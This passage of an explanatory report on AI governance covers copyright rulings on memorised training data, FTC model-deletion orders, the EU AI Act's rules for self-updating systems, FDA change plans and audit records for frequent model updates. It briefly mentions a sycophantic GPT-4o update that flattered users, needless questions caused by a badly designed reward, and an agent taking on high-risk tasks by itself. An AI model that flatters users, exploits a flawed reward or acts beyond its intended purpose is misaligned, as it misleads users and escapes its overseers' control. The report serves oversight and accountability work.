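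The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and outputs, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered the company to disclose its related revenue and pay damages. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised how hard it is to remove data from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further violations. The law firm suggests that OpenAI might comply by combining output filters, licences and retraining. A filter alone would keep the lyrics out of answers but leave the copy in the weights, which the order also covers.

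In the London case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the use of Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty withdrew its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The court therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful.

Getty also argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which UK law restricts people from importing and distributing. The judge accepted that software could be an infringing copy, and that training had exposed the model's weights to infringing copies of Getty's images. But Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that the model had learned patterns from the images without ever storing them. The judge ruled that making copies during training did not by itself make the model an infringing copy.

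The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The courts applied different laws to different models, and only the Munich court found that the model had memorised the works in the case. Because models memorise works unevenly, a court can reasonably find that a model contains a copy of one work without finding that it contains copies of everything it trained on.

Neither ruling is the last word. OpenAI has appealed, and a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

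The Munich court has since gone further in a case against Suno, which makes a music generator. In July 2026, it ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as weights or other data structures in a model in Germany. It also ordered the company to stop copying them for training in the United States and to stop offering the model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026).

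The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Such a file loses some of the original detail but is still a copy. The comparison works only for songs the model can reproduce, not those that merely influenced its style. The same chamber decided both German cases, so the Suno ruling is not independent support for the earlier one. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the Suno ruling was not yet enforceable.

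### Orders to destroy models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered a company to destroy a whole model, which avoids the problem of finding the data in its weights. This model deletion order is also called algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. The firm had to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived from it.

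The 2021 case against Everalbum shows how this works for a machine learning model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which could group photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. It combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to other businesses.

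In a settlement with the FTC, Everalbum agreed to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts
- numerical descriptions of users' faces that it had made without their express consent
- any facial recognition models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' photos

The last requirement matters most for a trained model, because without it Everalbum could have deleted the photos and face descriptions and kept selling technology trained on them. The FTC did not have to show how much any photo had contributed, because the order covered any model that had used the photos at all. Everalbum could still train a new model on lawfully obtained data.

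In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) counts at least nine FTC settlements after Cambridge Analytica that required companies to destroy algorithms. In 2022, for example, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

In 2023, the FTC applied the remedy to a company's use of an AI system. It accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition supplied by another company. Rite Aid had to delete data connected with the system and any models derived from that data, and ask outside companies that had received the data to do the same.

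The wording of a deletion order can determine whether it covers later versions of a self-improving system. Suppose a company uses an unlawful model's answers to train a successor, then deletes the first model. An order that covers only models trained directly on the original data might miss the successor. An order that covers everything "derived" from the data might include it, but investigators would need records of which model produced which training data.

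### A change of course at the FTC

The FTC now appears less willing to order deletion. In March 2026, it filed a proposed settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The agency alleged that OkCupid had given users' data to a facial recognition company despite its privacy policy. The data included nearly 3 million photos, according to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026).

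The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) in the OkCupid case forbids the companies to misrepresent how they collect, use, share and delete personal information, or what their privacy controls do. They must also keep records and report on their compliance. The order does not require them to pay any money or delete any data or models, although some websites reported that the settlement required them to destroy models. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one does not require a continuing compliance programme or notices to users.

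The facial recognition company that received the photos is not a defendant. Ordering OkCupid to delete its own models would not have removed the photos' influence from that company's technology. The FTC could have required OkCupid to ask the company to delete the photos and anything trained on them, as it did with Rite Aid, but it did not.

On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, also quote him as saying that all options remain available but a remedy must solve the problem. They note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require data deletion either.

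These cases fit a wider change in federal policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency then cancelled an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). That order had banned a service for generating reviews, so its cancellation is not a precedent for cancelling deletion orders. The FTC has not formally given up deletion as a remedy, and a future commission could use it again.

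### Arguments for and against destroying a model

The main argument for deleting the model is that a company should not profit from its own wrongdoing. If it pays a fine but keeps the model, it may still make a net profit.

Suppose unlawful data contributed $5 million of a model's $100 million value, and the developer expects a 20% chance of being caught. A $5 million fine would cost the developer $1 million on average, so using the data would still be profitable. If the penalty were losing the whole model, the average cost would be $20 million, and using the data would lose money.

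This also shows why deletion can be excessive. The threat works because the developer could lose 20 times what it gained from the unlawful data. But if the developer could train an equally good model on lawful data for $2 million, deletion would cost it only about $400,000 on average, too little to deter it. The effect of a deletion order depends largely on how much the model would cost to replace, which may have little to do with how serious the violation was.

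Lee concludes that deletion is often the wrong remedy, partly because AI systems usually combine data, models and software from several companies. Destroying a model can therefore hurt a business that relied on it without knowing about the violation, while the company responsible loses little. In the Rite Aid case, the models covered by the order were not necessarily the one whose use had caused the harm.

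Critics can also argue that if the developer had obeyed the law, it might still have trained a model on lawful data, though a slightly worse one. Its unlawful gain would then be the difference between the two models. A payment based on that difference would be more proportionate to the violation than deletion. But unlike deletion, it would require estimating the difference, and current methods of tracing behaviour to training data are rarely precise enough for that.

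Lee proposes judging a remedy by how well it fits the harm and how it affects everyone in the supply chain. Deleting a model makes most sense when it depends heavily on unlawful data and few innocent people rely on it. Everalbum's facial recognition models fit that description better than a general assistant trained on millions of documents, only one of which was an unlawful conversation.

### When nobody can isolate one record

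A court does not need to find a separate record in the weights before ordering a remedy, as the Munich rulings show. But it still has to choose between orders that do too little and orders that affect much more than the record. For the customer's May conversation, the main options are:

| Order | What it would do | What it would leave or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the conversation from files and notes | Keep that copy out of future training | The weights would stay the same |
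| Block the medical details in answers | Protect the customer from most disclosures | The details could remain in the weights |
| Edit the model | Make the details harder to produce | They could return after later training |
| Retrain from the April checkpoint | Remove the conversation's direct influence | The company would have to repeat two months of updates |
| Destroy the model | End use of the affected weights | Every user would lose the service, and successors might remain |

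A court could also award the customer compensation alongside any of these orders.

Under the EDPB's criteria, destroying the assistant over one conversation would be hard to justify if nobody could extract the details. Retraining would be easier to justify if the assistant revealed the customer's illness when strangers asked it ordinary questions. If the company had trained on thousands of medical conversations without a legal basis, an order to erase the model might be proportionate, especially if it had no reliable way to separate them out.

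The cost of a narrower remedy also depends on how the company built its system. Without the April checkpoint, for example, it might have to retrain from scratch. A court that was lenient because of this extra cost would reward the company for keeping poor records. Feasibility is a legitimate factor, but a court could give it less weight if the company created the difficulty.

A court or regulator could also set deadlines in stages. The company would immediately delete the conversation from its files and block the details, then remove the conversation's influence at its next full retraining. But a company that builds each update on the last might never retrain from a point before May unless the order set a date for doing so.

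## Who is accountable for a system that changes after it has been approved?

The company that releases each new version is usually accountable for it, but an approval or audit typically covers only one version. If a company released a version every five hours, the pace of Cursor's training cycle, an annual audit of one checkpoint would cover one of about 1,750 versions released that year.

Occasional tests of a live model can easily miss a short-lived fault. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, so an auditor who tested the live model on one random day of that year would have had about a 1.4% chance of seeing it, and testing on twelve random days would have raised the chance to about 15%. An auditor of a fast-changing system therefore also has to examine the update process, including what the company trains on, which tests a new version must pass, and who can stop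 a release.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot or coding assistant is not usually high-risk, but it can become high-risk if a company builds it into a hiring tool.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page says developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool retrained on its own biased results. Suppose the tool shortlists 50 of 100 qualified applicants from one group and 40 of 100 equally qualified applicants from another. If the company retrains the tool on the shortlist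 as examples of good candidates, the second group supplies 44% of them instead of half, and the next version may favour the first group more strongly.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit on such loops. Its wording concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover a behavior like Composer's needless questions, which came from a badly designed reward.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the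 technical documentation.

A provider could, for instance, plan to retrain a hiring tool every month on recent applications, with limits on how low its accuracy can fall and how much accuracy can differ between groups. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines several changes to such a tool in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

| Change to the hiring tool | New assessment needed? |
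|---|---|
| Retraining on recent data of the same kind | Not if it stays within limits the assessment covered |
| Adding staff attendance data and video analysis, and using the tool for promotions | Probably |
| Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it |
| Lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings | Unclear |

The exception gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body. A company could therefore write a vague description and approve it, although a regulator might later disagree.

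Assessing each product separately can also miss faults that arise between products. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The scoring system's maker recalibrates it within the approved plan, and the scores become more accurate. But the alarm system was tested with the old scores, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

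Most of these rules do not apply yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but an amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay covers Article 15 but leaves out the part of the Act that contains Article 43. Article 43 therefore formally applies already, but there is little to assess until the requirements take effect.

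The law applies its high-risk rules to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. It is unclear whether hundreds of small updates would add up to a significant change in design.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

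The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes generally require a new submission, but since 2022 federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

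The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve together with a change plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the original model when those details are missing.

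The plan set advance limits on how far performance could fall below that of the authorised version. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, could be at most 10 percentage points lower, as could specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Either gain could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a 10-point loss in either measure.

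Comparing each update with the originally authorised version prevents small losses from accumulating. If three successive updates each lowered sensitivity by 4 points, each would be within 10 points of the version before it, but the third would be 12 points below the original. However, the team that developed Fibresolve also ran the comparison, and a manufacturer that reused the same 300 patients for many updates could gradually tune the system to them.

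Fibresolve does not learn by itself between releases. Its developers made one planned change, tested it and released it. The FDA's guidance leaves room for more automation. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should specify whether they will make changes automatically or manually, and whether changes will differ between clinical sites. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

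No authorised device seems to retrain itself and deploy the result without human approval. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes AI devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation, though this is a general statement that isn't based on a check of every device. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI. The FDA has therefore not yet had to apply its approach to anything like a continually updated language model.

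*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had a change plan. The study's researchers do not know what discourages manufacturers from using change plans. Only 72% of the plans had published information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

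### What an accountable update process would record

An investigator who finds a fault in a frequently updated system needs to know which version introduced it and why the company released that version. For every update, the company would have to record what changed and why it released the new version.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Data sources, filters and the model version that produced any synthetic data | Whether a disputed conversation or a faulty model's outputs entered training |
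| Reward rules, including how the software handles invalid or missing responses | Whether training encouraged the fault |
| Results of every release test, including failed ones | What the company knew before the release |
| The checkpoints before and after the update | When the behaviour first appeared |
| The name of whoever approved the release, and the reasons | Who could have stopped it |

The second row would have exposed both of Composer's reward failures, but only if the record included the rule for discarding invalid tool calls as well as the reward formula.

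Checkpoints are the most expensive records to keep. For a model the size of K2-Horizon's largest, saving a version every five hours for a year would take about 1,300 terabytes. A company could save space by keeping every recent checkpoint but only one per week from earlier months, along with the data and settings needed to repeat the updates in between. Records of data sources can conflict with duties to erase data. If the log identified each conversation by a code, the company could delete the text and still know which updates had used it.

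AEGIS, a process that Afdideh and colleagues designed for medical AI, shows how a company could make release decisions consistent. After each round of retraining, software compares the new model with fixed requirements and assigns one of four outcomes: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject. It separately raises an alarm if the version already in use appears to be failing.

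The researchers tested this on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model had a sensitivity of 0.723, and clinicians had to review any new version that fell more than 0.015 below that. One update scored 0.702, which was above the absolute minimum but 0.021 below the original, so AEGIS sent it for review. When deliberately corrupted data cut sensitivity to 0.428, AEGIS rejected the new model and also raised an alarm about the old one. A company in that situation has no safe version to release and can't simply leave the current one running.

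Most of these tests were staged to check whether the rules worked as designed, with thresholds chosen for illustration. A more realistic test measured how well AEGIS could detect that patient data came from a different hospital. AEGIS caught every case only with batches of 500 patients or more. A system that updates every few hours might therefore release several versions before it had enough data to detect a change in its users.

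A record of who approved a release is useful only if that person had the authority and information to refuse it. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility for serious risks into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that companies must describe who holds these roles and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. When updates are frequent, someone must also fill the roles at night and at weekends, or releases must wait.

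### What the largest developers must disclose

US states have begun to regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but they do not require a record of every update. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

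SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model or substantially modified version of one. As with the AI Act, it is unclear when a series of small updates becomes a substantial modification.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). For a model that changes often, the value of such an audit will depend on whether the auditor examines releases throughout the year. The auditor could choose 20 updates at random and check that each one passed the required tests, or submit a deliberately flawed checkpoint to see whether the company's process blocks it.

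Incident reports can miss problems that develop gradually. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse event reports for AI medical devices, which found that the reporting system cannot capture a gradual decline because no single event triggers a report. For the same reason, a frontier developer's incident reports could miss sycophancy that increases slightly with each update.

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies they evaluate, where they are better placed to notice gradual changes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work at the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more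 limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

This access could show evaluators how a company makes release decisions, which testing a finished model cannot. But it depends on agreements with the companies, which determine what evaluators see. Regulators can have stronger powers. Under the EU's amended AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can order a company within its remit to give access to its systems and to retain data and documents, although a retention order helps only if the company created the records.

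### Dividing responsibility

Several companies may have shaped one model. Suppose a software vendor buys a general model and retrains it every month on doctors' reactions to the model's advice. After six months, the model stops recommending an important follow-up test. The base model's developer may have caused the fault in the original training, or the vendor may have caused it in the retraining. Doctors may also have contributed by repeatedly dismissing the recommendation when they were busy.

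Saved checkpoints can help settle this. If the base model also omits the test, the fault probably started there, although the vendor should still have caught it before release. If the omission first appears in the fourth monthly version, the vendor's data and reward rules for that month are the more likely cause. Some faults will have both causes, for example when later training strengthens a weak tendency in the base model.

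The AI Act assigns legal responsibility without requiring this technical answer. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. So does a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one, for instance by building a recruitment tool on a chatbot. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new one. Under the amended Act, this help includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

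A customer can therefore become a provider without intending to develop AI. In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a tool for screening job applicants, then adds its own staff data and uses the tool for decisions about staff promotions. The retailer would probably take over responsibility for the modified system, even though it may know little about how the original model was trained.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody deliberately changes the system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of an agent that can act across a company's information systems and begins performing high-risk tasks by itself. The Act's rule depends on someone modifying the intended purpose, so CERRE suggests regulators may need to issue further guidance.

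The case for holding individual users responsible is the weakest. The vendor, not the doctor, decided that a doctor's dismissal of a recommendation should count against similar advice for other patients, and only the vendor can see the combined effect of thousands of reactions. A user who deliberately feeds the system misleading responses is more to blame, but Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against attempts to manipulate training data.

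### When release rules delay corrections

Strict release rules can leave people using a faulty version for longer. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* cautions that unclear EU rules may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

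If OpenAI had needed a 30-day review before rolling back GPT-4o, users would have had the flattering model for another month. A regulator could avoid this delay by letting companies return to a previously approved version immediately and reviewing the decision afterwards. That would not help if the older version also had a serious fault, or if the correction required new training.

A company could have to remove a person's data from a high-risk system promptly and also reassess the system before releasing the edited version. CERRE includes this kind of removal, called unlearning, among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks, and unlearning methods can damage a model's other abilities.

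Change plans offer a partial solution because a manufacturer can have a type of correction approved in advance. Even when a full reassessment is necessary, EU product guidance does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to CERRE. But these aspects are hard to identify in a neural network, since one update can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the data used for the update.

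A company can also choose to release less often. If it trained every five hours but released one version a week, auditors would have 52 versions a year to examine instead of about 1,750, and could test each one for longer. Feedback would be less current, however, because users would be reacting to a model up to a week behind the one in training. The company could keep a faster release process for urgent faults only, with a named person in charge and a full review afterwards.
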